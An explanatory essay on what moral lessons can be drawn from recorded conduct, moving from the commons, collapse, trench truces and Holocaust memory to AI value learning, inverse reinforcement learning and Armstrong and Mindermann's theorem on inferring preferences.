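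Suppose ten herders use a pasture that already has as many cows as it can support. An extra cow earns its owner 100 francs a year. It also eats grass that the other animals need, which costs the herders 150 francs in total, or 15 francs each. The owner therefore gains 85 francs, the other nine lose 135 between them, and the group is 50 francs worse off.

Each herder does better by adding a cow, whatever the others do. If the other nine hold back, adding one earns 85 francs instead of nothing. If the other nine all add one, a herder who holds back loses 135 francs, while one who joins in loses only 50. So all ten add a cow, and each ends up 50 francs poorer than if nobody had. They can understand this and still be unable to stop, because no herder controls what the others do.

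Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". He proposed private ownership or public control, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He used pastures to illustrate his main subject, population growth, and wanted society to give up the freedom to have as many children as one likes. He also openly stated the value judgment behind his recommendations. He admitted that private property combined with inheritance is unjust, but held that "injustice is preferable to total ruin".

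### How Törbel kept its meadows

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, looked for people who had shared a pasture, forest or irrigation system for a long time. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described cases from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. The youngest arrangement was more than a century old. One case was Törbel, a farming village in the Swiss canton of Valais that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied in detail.

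Families in Törbel owned their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but shared the high pastures where their cows grazed in summer. In 1483 the villagers signed articles that set up an association to manage the shared land. Under the articles, a stranger who bought land in the village didn't acquire any right to the common pasture.

A rule written down in 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows up to the pasture than they could feed during the winter. A farmer with enough hay for four cows could send four, but he couldn't buy a fifth in spring and fatten it at his neighbours' expense. Villagers didn't have to survey the grass or argue about each family's fair share, and they could easily check that the rule was followed, because everyone in a small village knew how many cows a neighbour had kept through the winter. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and had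 an incentive to enforce it because he kept half of the money.

In the example of the ten herders, an extra cow is worth 85 francs to its owner, so a fine will deter him only if its amount multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than 85. In a village where neighbours notice nine violations out of ten, a fine of 100 francs is enough, since 0.9 × 100 is 90. An inspector from a distant capital who catches one violation in ten would have to charge more than 850. This is one reason Ostrom thought users could often enforce rules more cheaply than a government could.

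Ostrom listed the features that the lasting arrangements shared. They had clear boundaries and rules suited to local conditions, most of the people affected could help to change the rules, and users had cheap ways to settle disputes. The people who monitored the resource were the users or answered to them, and penalties usually began small and rose with repeated offences. Ostrom had picked these cases because they had lasted, which made them weak evidence of why they lasted, but she also compared them with failures, including Turkish fisheries and a Sri Lankan irrigation project, that lacked several of these features. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence supported most of her list well.

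Hardin and Ostrom recommended different policies mainly because they described different situations. Hardin's herders never talk to each other, exclude outsiders or fine cheats, so only a private owner or the state can prevent overgrazing. The farmers Ostrom described in Törbel did all three. Both writers thought a ruined pasture was a bad result, so evidence could bring their views closer, and to some extent it did. Hardin wrote in the 1990s that he should have called his subject the *unmanaged* commons.

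His argument still applies where users cannot keep others out or see what they take, as on much of the open ocean. The problem is worse when the damage is slow. Farmers could probably see overgrazing within a few summers, but the palms of Rapa Nui took about 70 years to bear fruit, and Diamond thought only old people would have noticed the forest shrinking.

Törbel weakens Hardin's claim that people must choose between injustice and ruin, since its villagers avoided ruin without dividing the pasture or handing it to the state. But access to the pasture was unequal. Farmers with more private meadow could feed more cows in winter, and so received more of the common grass in summer. Families from outside could live in the village without gaining any right to graze. A reader who believes that lasting practices are good will approve of these rules because they survived for nearly five centuries,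 but their survival alone might not justify them to a newcomer without grazing rights.

### When collapse helps the survivors

Calling an event a "collapse" usually both describes and condemns it, much like calling it a "massacre". In 2009 a group of scholars answered Diamond in the book *Questioning Collapse*. According to Savage Minds' *questioning collapse* (2010), they preferred to speak of "resilience", because societies change more often than they end, and the descendants of the Maya and the Easter Islanders are still alive. Diamond, who was counting deaths rather than looking at whether a people had endured, replied that it made no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" if everyone in it ended up dead.

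In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp questions whether collapse is bad for most people. His "Goliaths" are states and empires in which a few people control the labour and food of many. Because these states taxed, conscripted and enslaved their subjects, he argues, their fall often left ordinary people freer and better fed. His examples include the western Roman Empire. People grew taller and healthier after it fell, according to studies of skeletons.

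Historians who regard the end of Rome as a catastrophe have a strong reply, which Bryan Ward-Perkins set out twenty years earlier in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*. Under Roman rule, even fairly humble households used well-made pottery and had tiled roofs. In Britain after the Romans left, potters stopped using the wheel, coins went out of everyday use, people almost entirely stopped building in stone and brick, and cattle became smaller. These changes probably affected ordinary people as well as the rich.

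Both kinds of evidence could be sound, since people can eat better and still own worse pots. The taller skeletons also come from people who survived the collapse or were born after it. If war and disease kill many people, the rest may grow taller because they have more land each. Suppose a society of 100 people with a welfare of 5 units each shrinks to 60 people with 7 units each. Average welfare has risen, but total welfare has fallen from 500 to 420. The change is an improvement by the first measure and a loss by the second, and neither measure is much use to someone who thinks that no benefit to survivors can make up for the deaths.

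Kemp thinks a collapse today would be far worse than past ones, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people no longer know how to feed themselves without a global economy. A reader could therefore accept everything he writes about Rome and still want to protect existing institutions.

### Truces in the trenches

Cooperation can be as hard to judge as collapse. British and German soldiers met between the lines in the Christmas truce of 1914, and quieter arrangements continued for much of the First World War. The sociologist Tony Ashworth described them in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), using soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. In quiet sectors, neither side fired during meals or shelled the roads that brought up the other's food. Gunners ordered to fire did so at the same place and time every day, so that the enemy could keep out of the way. Ashworth estimated that soldiers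 practised some form of this "live and let live" on about a third of their spells in the trenches.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod later explained the truces much as Ostrom explained Törbel. The same units faced each other for weeks, each could see what the other did, and each could punish a violation, often by firing two or three shells for every one it received. Neither side needed to like or trust the other. Snipers sometimes hit the same spot on a wall repeatedly to show they were missing on purpose.

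Commanders wanted to wear the enemy down and treated the truces as a failure of duty. A British court martial convicted Captain Iain Colquhoun of the Scots Guards for allowing a short truce at Christmas 1915, though he received only a reprimand. Orders to be more aggressive did little, because soldiers could fire and deliberately miss. Ashworth thought raids did more to end the truces. Commanders sent small parties into enemy trenches and expected them to bring back prisoners or other proof of a fight, which was hard to fake. Each raid also gave the other side a reason to retaliate.

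German troops were occupying Belgium and much of northern France, where they deported civilians for forced labour. A Belgian who wanted the occupation to end could think that an understanding between the two front lines harmed her, even though the soldiers were trying to stay alive in a war they hadn't chosen.

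## The Holocaust: agreement on the verdict and disagreement on the lesson

Decent people can disagree about the lessons of a truce in the trenches or the fall of Rome, so disagreement about those events may not prove much. Perhaps other events do have a moral that every reasonable person would recognize. Between 1941 and 1945, Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, and nearly everyone who accepts the record judges this an extreme wrong.

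This objection claims that the record itself produced the condemnation and that the condemnation tells people what to do next. Allied conduct during the war tests the second claim. In December 1942 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and other Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews and promised to punish those responsible. Four months later British and American officials met in Bermuda to discuss refugees but agreed on no large rescue. Allied officials often argued that winning the war was the quickest way to stop the killing. That may have been an excuse, but someone horrified by the murders could have believed it.

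### Marrus's doubts

The Canadian historian Michael Marrus (2016), in *Lessons of the Holocaust*, sorts the lessons people have drawn since then into early, Jewish, Israeli and universal ones. One of the absurd examples he includes is a 2012 video in which Joseph Wurzelbacher, a Republican candidate for Congress in Ohio, argued that gun control had stopped Europe's Jews from defending themselves. Germany defeated the Polish and French armies within weeks, even though both had tanks and artillery. Wurzelbacher seems to have started with a policy and looked for an event to support it.

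Marrus also doubts more respectable lessons. Schools often use the Holocaust to teach tolerance, but he points out that intolerance has been common throughout history and has usually not led to genocide, so intolerance alone can't explain much. He also doesn't think that more courage or sympathy among ordinary people would have changed Nazi policy. He is probably right about the policy, but courage did save lives. In October 1943 Danes helped more than 7,000 Jews escape by boat to Sweden. A teacher can hope that pupils would do the same without claiming that such courage would have stopped Hitler.

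Marrus concludes that no definitive lessons follow from the Holocaust, and that the ones people proclaim reflect their own values and interests. His main message, "beware of lessons", is itself a lesson, as is Hegel's remark that nations never learn from history. *There are lessons to learn*, a review in the Jewish Independent, called Marrus's book essential but frustrating. Most of his objections concern causes, so they don't affect someone who opposes racism because it is wrong, whether or not it leads to genocide.

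### Four views in Israel

People with close ties to the victims disagree about the lesson too. Survivors made up about a third of Israel's Jewish population in its first years. *The Holocaust in Israeli Political Culture* (Lustick, 2017) describes four ways Israeli Jews have understood the Holocaust.

Israel's founders mostly treated the Holocaust as confirmation that Jews could not be safe without a state of their own, which Lustick calls a Zionist proof-text. In 1955 the historian and politician Ben-Zion Dinur said its fundamental lesson was that exile was "a transgression and a sin" as well as a misfortune. School textbooks praised the Jews who had fought in the ghettos and described the deaths of those sent to the camps as a shameful surrender.

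The same leaders also expected the world's guilt and sympathy over the Holocaust to fade, and they wanted to use them while they lasted. This was more a plan for using the Holocaust's memory than a lesson drawn from it. It was one reason the government negotiated reparations from West Germany in the early 1950s, although many Israelis were furious and a mob attacked the parliament.

In 1961 an Israeli court tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportations to the death camps. The trial drew attention to the Holocaust as a lesson in human rights for all peoples. This view had little success in Israeli schools, and the education ministry rejected a textbook based on it as "too revolutionary". Lustick thinks that since the 1980s most Israeli Jews have instead understood the Holocaust as a template for Jewish life. In this view, non-Jews are always a potential mortal danger, and a Jew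 must above all avoid being a sucker who trusts them. He believes this makes it harder for Israelis to see chances of agreement with their neighbours.

Michman, DellaPergola and colleagues (2017), in *A Reply to Ian Lustick's Article*, call Lustick's essay a political argument presented as scholarship. They ask how he knows that there are four constructions rather than three or eight, and suggest that all of them have competed for most of Israel's history. Lustick had already written that his list was not closed and that other researchers might divide it differently, so the number matters less than his claim that one view dominates. In a 2009 survey that he cites, 98 per cent of Jewish Israelis said that remembering the Holocaust was a guiding principle of their lives. The figure shows how important the memory is, but people who took it as a reason to shelter refugees would have given the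 same answer as people who took it as a reason to trust nobody. The philosopher Avi Sagi writes in the journal *Azure* that even if the Holocaust is central to Jewish identity, it does not follow that it ought to be.

### Protecting others and protecting oneself

In a speech to the German parliament in 1998, the Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer proposed three new commandments: that people and their descendants should never become perpetrators, never allow themselves to become victims, and never stand by during mass murder. These include a duty of self-defence and a duty to protect any threatened group, and a person can often honour both. For example, one of Menachem Begin's first acts as prime minister of Israel in 1977 was to admit 66 Vietnamese refugees whom an Israeli ship had rescued at sea. Begin, who had lost his parents and a brother in the Holocaust, compared them to the Jewish refugees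 whom other countries had turned away before the war, and he could help them without putting any Israeli at risk.

The duties conflict when protecting strangers endangers one's own people. Suppose a massacre begins across the border of a small state. Its ministers agree that opening the border would save 5,000 foreigners, and that attackers hidden among them would kill ten citizens. A minister who counts every life equally will open it. One who gives citizens extra weight will close it if she values each citizen's life above 500 foreign lives. Another may believe that a government must never sacrifice its own people for strangers, and close it regardless of the numbers. They could all condemn the Holocaust equally strongly but still disagree about the border.

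Each side can find support in the record. The conference in Bermuda suggests that a people in danger should not count on others for rescue. But Switzerland was also putting its own safety first when it turned back thousands of Jewish refugees during the war. If every state had a duty only to its own people, a people without a state would have nobody to protect it.

The two sides can even draw their lessons from the same cause. The Nazis stripped German Jews of citizenship before killing them, and Zionists concluded that Jews needed a state. According to Lustick, some Israelis have concluded that statelessness is a mortal danger to anyone, and have used this and other lessons of the Holocaust to criticise Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. *The Shoah as Israel's political trope* (2001) finds that both Left and Right in Israel have used the Holocaust, although it objects to the lesson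 "that the world is against us".

Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 to attack the Palestine Liberation Organization, Begin told his cabinet that the alternative was Treblinka, one of the Nazi death camps. A leader who accepts the comparison fears extermination, so even a slight suspicion that the opponent is an aggressor can justify an attack. If a needless war would do 10 units of harm and yielding to an aggressor would do 990, war does less expected harm once the probability that the opponent is an aggressor exceeds 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. But the figure of 990 is partly a factual claim, and critics could dispute it because the PLO, though it had killed many Israelis, did not have the means to exterminate them.

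Two of Bauer's commandments conflict over nuclear weapons. In its account of Ben-Gurion's thinking, Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust and Israel's Domestic, Foreign and Security Policy* describes unconventional deterrence as the logical conclusion of the doctrine of "never again". A nuclear deterrent makes a state much less likely to become a victim of extermination, but it works by threatening to kill enormous numbers of another country's civilians. Someone who puts the commandment against becoming a perpetrator first may find that threat intolerable.

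### White's plots and the facts

The American historian Hayden White argued that people get different morals from the same events because a list of events has no plot, so a historian has to supply one. He called this emplotment, and in *Metahistory* (1973) he distinguished four kinds, which *Stories About History* (2002) lists as romance, comedy, tragedy and satire. Karl Marx, for example, told the French upheavals of 1848–51 as a farce, while Victor Hugo and Pierre-Joseph Proudhon wrote tragic and comic versions. White argued that the historical record gives no grounds for preferring one interpretation of its meaning to another.

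His theory fits some of the disagreement in Israel. In 2012 a path opened in Jerusalem between Yad Vashem, the national Holocaust memorial, and Mount Herzl, where Israel buries its soldiers. Its sign describes the walk as a voyage "from catastrophe to rebirth". A historian who ended the story with the Nuremberg trials, or with the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, could leave readers with a different moral from the same facts about the camps.

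The historian Saul Friedlander invited White to defend his views at a 1990 conference in Los Angeles, and published the papers as *Probing the Limits of Representation* (1992). Friedlander wanted to know whether the Holocaust limited the stories people could acceptably tell about it. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg attacked White most harshly. White had once written that the truth of the Zionist interpretation of the Holocaust lay in its effectiveness in justifying Israeli policies. Ginzburg replied that by this standard the account of Robert Faurisson, a French Holocaust denier, would also be true if it proved effective. He argued that even one witness brings historians closer to what happened. Partisan Review (1994) found the attack unfair, because White had not said that anyone could deny that the events took place. But Ginzburg was right about the remark on effectiveness, because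 a story can be useful to a government and still be false.

White conceded in his own paper, which a Zagreb journal later published in Croatian as *Historijska pripovjednost i problem istine u historijskom prikazivanju* (2004), that critics could appeal to the facts to reject a comic or pastoral history of the Third Reich. They could do so only if its author offered the story as a literal account and claimed to have found the plot in the events themselves. The objection would not apply to an author who used a cheerful plot ironically, to mock other people's cheerful histories. White also praised *Maus*, Art Spiegelman's comic book about his father's survival, which draws Jews as mice and Germans as cats. A supposedly low form of storytelling could therefore treat the subject seriously.

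In *How should we write the History of the Holocaust?*, Stone (2011) reports that the intellectual historian Martin Jay thought this concession undercut White's whole critique. Stone disagrees, because White still held that historians give events their meaning through moral and aesthetic choices. Jay also argued that events already have meaning when they reach historians, since the people who lived through them described them in words. The archive that Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues buried in the Warsaw ghetto supports him, because they already understood what they were recording as a crime.

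Facts can undermine a misleading plot more than White allowed. In 1986 the German historian Andreas Hillgruber proposed telling the German army's defence of the eastern front in 1944–45 as a tragedy. White observed that this broke no rule of professional history. Hillgruber's critics replied that by fighting on, the army had given the Nazis time to murder Jews whom an earlier surrender might have saved. Even if every statement in Hillgruber's story were accurate, leaving this out would still matter, at least to readers who care about those lives.

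Holocaust denial is a different kind of dispute, because a denier gets the events wrong. In 2000 a London judge rejected a libel claim by the writer David Irving against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. After examining Irving's use of documents, the judge found that he had deliberately misrepresented the evidence. No court could settle the argument between Begin and his critics that way, because they agreed about what the Nazis had done. Someone who draws a universal lesson can also get the facts wrong, by leaving out the Nazis' particular aim of destroying the Jews. But a person can fully acknowledge that aim and still conclude that every people deserves the same protection.

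### Where the condemnation came from

The Allied governments that condemned the murders in 1942 were applying moral standards they already had. Knowing about the murders was not enough to make someone condemn them. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, knew more about the killings than almost anyone, yet in October 1943 he told SS generals in Poznań that they were exterminating the Jews and called this a glorious page in their history. His praise is in the historical record along with the testimony of the victims.

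But Himmler was also wrong about the facts. He said in the same speech that the Germans had a right to destroy a people that wanted to destroy them. The Jews had no such plan, and without it his argument fails. His error helps explain why the verdict can seem to come directly from the record. Nearly every moral code forbids killing people who have done no harm, so readers who learn that the victims were innocent condemn the killers at once and may not notice that they have applied a norm. But someone who admitted that the Jews threatened nobody and still thought their lives worthless would be making a terrible moral mistake without being wrong about any event.

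The record can still change moral judgments. In the 1950s many Israelis despised the victims for going to their deaths "like sheep to the slaughter". During the Eichmann trial they heard survivors describe on the radio how little chance there had been to resist, and Lustick reports that their contempt turned to sympathy. These listeners may have already believed that people deserve blame only for what they could have avoided, and changed their minds about what the victims could have done. Horror at the Holocaust also helped persuade governments to adopt the Genocide Convention in 1948. That is good evidence that the record influenced those governments, although events can move people towards bad norms as well as good ones.

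Readers who accept that the Holocaust was wrong can reject as false any norm that implies it was permissible. This doesn't break Hume's Law, because the argument starts from a moral verdict. The test rules out the principle that officials may do whatever their government orders, and the view that the strong may do whatever they can. The duty to protect any threatened group passes, and so does a duty of self-defence that allows force only against real attackers. A duty of self-defence that let a state destroy a whole people because it feared them would fail, since that was Himmler's justification.

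## Inferring human values from recorded conduct

Himmler praised mass murder, so a reader might set aside what people say about right and wrong and try to infer their values from what they did. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposed that machines should learn about people in roughly this way.

Russell states the proposal as three principles in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. It should begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell says "preferences" rather than "values" because he means everything people want, including things like pizza, and not only their moral principles.

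Much of the evidence is in writing. Russell points to the vast record of books, films and broadcasts, nearly all of it about people doing things and other people being upset about it. He thinks even tedious Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper traded for barley give some insight into what people wanted. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he adds that a machine could form a general picture of human preferences from novels and other books, then refine it for each person it meets. He knows the record includes propaganda and lies, and wants machines to treat a statement as a move in a game rather than as a fact.

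Russell wants a machine to infer people's wishes from the conduct it reads about, not to copy that conduct. He imagines an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. The machine should learn that the official wants his children to be educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody.

### From conduct to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each action. To earn as much reward as possible over time, it gradually learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's policy and looks for a reward that would explain it.

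Russell's example is his colleague Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters. Copying an expert pilot's control movements works badly, because conditions never repeat exactly. Abbeel's algorithm instead infers the path the pilot is trying to fly. It can then fly that path better than the pilot, who reacts more slowly and makes small mistakes.

An algorithm of this kind needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A common one is noisy rationality, under which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose a general has captured a city and can burn it or spare it. Sparing it is worth 0 to him. Burning it is worth 1 if he likes burning cities and −1 if he doesn't, so the probability that he burns it is 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. An observer who starts with even odds will multiply the odds that the general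 likes burning cities by about 2.7 each time he burns one. After ten cities, the odds are more than 22,000 to 1. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption that he usually does what he wants.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants, assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner *p* turns those wants into conduct, and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, *p*(*R*) = π.

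Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can predict what the person would do in any situation. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward produced that policy.

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a procedure that derives a policy from a reward function) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the given policy whatever reward function it receives. Conduct alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

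An AI system that acts on someone's behalf could be dangerous if it can't rule out any reward function from that person's conduct. A policy's regret is the highest total reward available minus the total the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the system follows, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. That reward function might describe what the person really wants.

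### Three generals

Suppose a general burns every city that resists him and spares every city that surrenders. The natural explanation is that he is an "eager general", who wants to do exactly this and is good at acting on what he wants.

A perverse general has the eager general's reward with its sign reversed, so he hates burning the cities that resist and hates sparing the others. But his planner always picks the action he likes least, so he burns and spares the same cities as the eager general. Armstrong and Mindermann write −*p* for the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel, and the two planner-reward pairs produce the same policy.

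A general could also be indifferent, with a reward of zero whatever happens. His planner makes him burn cities that resist and spare the rest regardless of what he wants, perhaps out of habit.

More campaigns will not help an observer distinguish the eager, perverse and indifferent generals. Suppose she gives the eager general a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.1 each. She gives the remaining 0.2 to a merciful general who wants to spare every city and acts competently on that wish. When the general burns the first city that resists, she can eliminate the merciful general, and the other probabilities rise to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. All three remaining explanations predict every later burning with certainty, so after a hundred campaigns the probabilities will be the same, and the eager general will still be six times as likely as the perverse one, as he was at the start.

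Observing someone in new circumstances can resolve a more ordinary ambiguity about their motives. A general who eagerly burns cities might enjoy it, or he might only want to frighten the next city into surrendering. If he still burned a city when nobody else would hear of it, that would be evidence that he enjoyed it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if someone acts perfectly on their wants, observing them in a few well-chosen environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, leaving mostly superficial uncertainty, such as the scale of the reward. But if the observer doesn't know how the general turns his wants into actions, every explanation of his conduct still has a perverse counterpart, however many environments the observer tries.

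Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is better understood as an extreme case of underdetermination than as an instance of the is–ought gap. They call it the latter, with conduct as the "is" and the reward as the "ought", but a statement about what someone wants is also descriptive. An observer who somehow confirmed that the general wanted to burn the city would still not know whether he ought to have burned it. The underdetermination arises earlier, when the observer tries to infer what the general wanted from what he did.

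### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. The perverse general seems contrived, so the principle might seem to rule him out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

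A program that describes a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can construct three absurd pairs with a few more instructions:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that follows the policy regardless
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
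- a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward

With the second pair, every blunder a person ever made was exactly what they wanted. All three are close to the minimum length.

An accurate account of a person has to separate mistakes from wants, so it is probably longer than one that doesn't. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of such effects. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the person's policy doesn't settle that disagreement.

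Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, an absurd pair takes 10,050, and the accurate pair takes 12,000. If each extra bit halves a pair's initial probability, the absurd pair starts out 2^1950 times as likely as the accurate one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accurate pair is longer but do not prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account of a person. Even if they are wrong, the reversed pair remains a problem, since reversing a planner and a reward takes only a short instruction. One pair could be a few bits shorter than its reverse, but the shorter one might not be the right one. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the accurate pair is the symbol "0", but they would already have to know which pair is accurate.

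### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions.

The most obvious assumption for inferring values from conduct is that people usually try to get what they want. Russell applies it to Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, but the sensible inference is that he wanted to win and could not calculate far enough ahead. Russell suggests that people infer this partly by using their own minds as a model of other minds. A machine can't do this, so he thinks its designers will need help from psychology and neuroscience.

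Evolution doesn't rule out the perverse general. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, whatever desires produce it, and an animal that hated food but always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as one that liked food and did what it wanted. The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a better reason to reject such explanations. He argued that we can't interpret people as having beliefs and desires at all unless we treat them as largely rational. On this view, someone who says that the general hates everything he does, and does it for that reason, has misunderstood what it is to hate something.

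This works well against the perverse general, but less well against ordinary mistakes. Suppose a general burns resisting cities reluctantly, because he wrongly believes that each one hides an army that will attack him from behind. An algorithm that assumes he knows the facts will infer, with growing confidence, that he likes burning cities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward is wrong. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. But they also cite a 2021 study in which poor models led to large errors and better models reduced them, so improving the models' account of human psychology should help.

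Faster algorithms still need an assumption about how rational people are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that uses standard machine-learning tools to estimate what a person tends to do and then calculate a reward. The method assumes a form of noisy rationality. But for any pattern of behavior that gives every action some chance, there is a reward that makes the behavior fit this assumption, so a good fit is no evidence that the person was rational. If they weren't, the calculated reward may not be what they wanted.

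A machine can also become certain of something false. Russell imagines a robot that is sure its owner, Harriet, values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents. If she actually values it at 12 cents, the longer the robot watches her, the more certain it will become that she values it at 25 cents.

### Using what people say

The easiest way to learn what people want is often to ask them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that telling a machine you would like coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it yourself at that time for several days so the machine can learn by watching.

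But speech is also conduct, so the theorem covers it. The perverse general would say he was delighted with the fire. An observer who relies on testimony has to assume that people usually try to say truthfully what they want, which is reasonable in a kitchen but less so in a military memoir. When the Roman general Titus captured Jerusalem in 70 CE, his army burned the Temple. The historian Josephus wrote that Titus wanted to save it and that a soldier started the fire against his wishes. Sulpicius Severus, a Christian writing more than three centuries later, reported that Titus had argued for destroying it. Josephus knew Titus, but he lived in Rome under the patronage of Titus's family, which gave him a reason to make Titus look merciful.

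Conduct is easier to interpret when a person wants the observer to understand. In one of Russell's examples, Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But a robot is watching, and its own production will depend on what she makes: 90 staples, worth $49.50, if she makes two staples, or 50 of each item, worth $50, if she makes one of each. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 10 cents of her own production to gain 50 cents from the robot's. An observer who thought she was working alone would misread her choice. People in the historical record often acted for an audience too, but rarely to help later readers learn what they wanted.

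Comparisons can be especially informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what different kinds of data reveal about a reward. If a noisily rational person prefers one course of action to another 73 per cent of the time, the preferred course is worth about 1 unit more to them. If they prefer it 95 per cent of the time, the difference is about 3 units. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only which course they preferred, not by how much. However, a historian can't observe these frequencies for a decision made once, such as Titus's decision about the fate of the Temple.

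### Acting on a partly known reward

An observer may not need to know the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If every function in a group recommends the same action, uncertainty about which one is correct is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision.

This uncertainty can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose storming a city leaves it intact half the time and in ruins half the time, and a general's choices show that storming is worth 2 units to him on average. He might value an intact city at 10 and a ruined one at −6, or the other way round, since both average 2. If a new weapon always leaves the city intact, storming is worth either 10 or −6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of data, a reward learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another.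 The proof applies when the reward can depend on an action's outcome. Researchers could avoid the problem by assuming the reward depends only on the situation and the action, but that would be an odd assumption for a general who cares whether the city survives. A machine that learned values from ancient wars and applied them to modern ones could easily face this problem.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) concerns what to do when several rewards fit the data. One cautious rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. But if burning a city is worth 1 to the eager general and −1 to the perverse one, and sparing it is worth the reverse, both actions have a worst case of −1, so the rule doesn't help the general's assistant choose between them.

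Russell proposes that the machine ask before acting. Suppose a robot thinks a hotel booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Harriet, with all values equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she likes the hotel and accepts it, with an average value of 30. Otherwise she refuses, and the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. But if Harriet approved only the hotels she disliked, asking would be worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. Asking helps only if her answer is a reasonably good guide to what she wants.

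### Learning values from law

John Nay, a researcher in AI and law, proposed in 2022 that AI systems should learn society's values from law. Statutes, contracts and court decisions contain judgments about conduct as well as descriptions of it. Nay suggests turning cases into training examples that give the situation, the available actions, the action taken and whether it met a legal standard. For example, a model could learn from a case that a trustee breached her duty when she sold her client's house to herself cheaply. The model would not first have to work out what she wanted.

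Nay particularly values standards, which are less exact than rules. A rule against driving above 60 miles an hour is clear, but a driver who obeyed it might get a dying passenger to hospital too late. A standard such as "drive reasonably" covers situations that nobody foresaw, and courts have spent centuries working out what such phrases require. Nay also argues that law has an advantage over ethics, because democracies already have accepted ways to make laws and settle disputes about them. He wants only humans to make the law, so that it keeps expressing human views.

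Courts need assumptions to infer what people intended. In 1960 Britain's highest court held that a person could be presumed to intend the natural and probable results of his actions. Parliament changed the rule for England and Wales in 1967, so that juries would consider all the evidence and need not infer intent from the result alone. A model trained on cases from before and after the change would learn two ways of inferring intention from conduct.

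Law is also an incomplete guide to values, since it is usually legal to lie or to make a child cry. Democratic procedures can produce terrible laws, as when the United States Congress ordered citizens in 1850 to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. Nay accepts that law is imperfect but thinks no other source of shared values would win enough support. That may be a good reason to use law, but the reason depends on a norm about legitimacy, namely that machines should follow what democratic institutions decide.

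### Knowing values and adopting them

Russell says that a robot watching him in the morning should learn that he wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. He compares such machines to criminologists, who study criminals without becoming criminals. Learning people's preferences without adopting them keeps the machine from copying the worst conduct in the record, but knowing what people want then gives it no reason to help them. Designers have to supply that reason by building in Russell's first principle, that the machine should satisfy human preferences.

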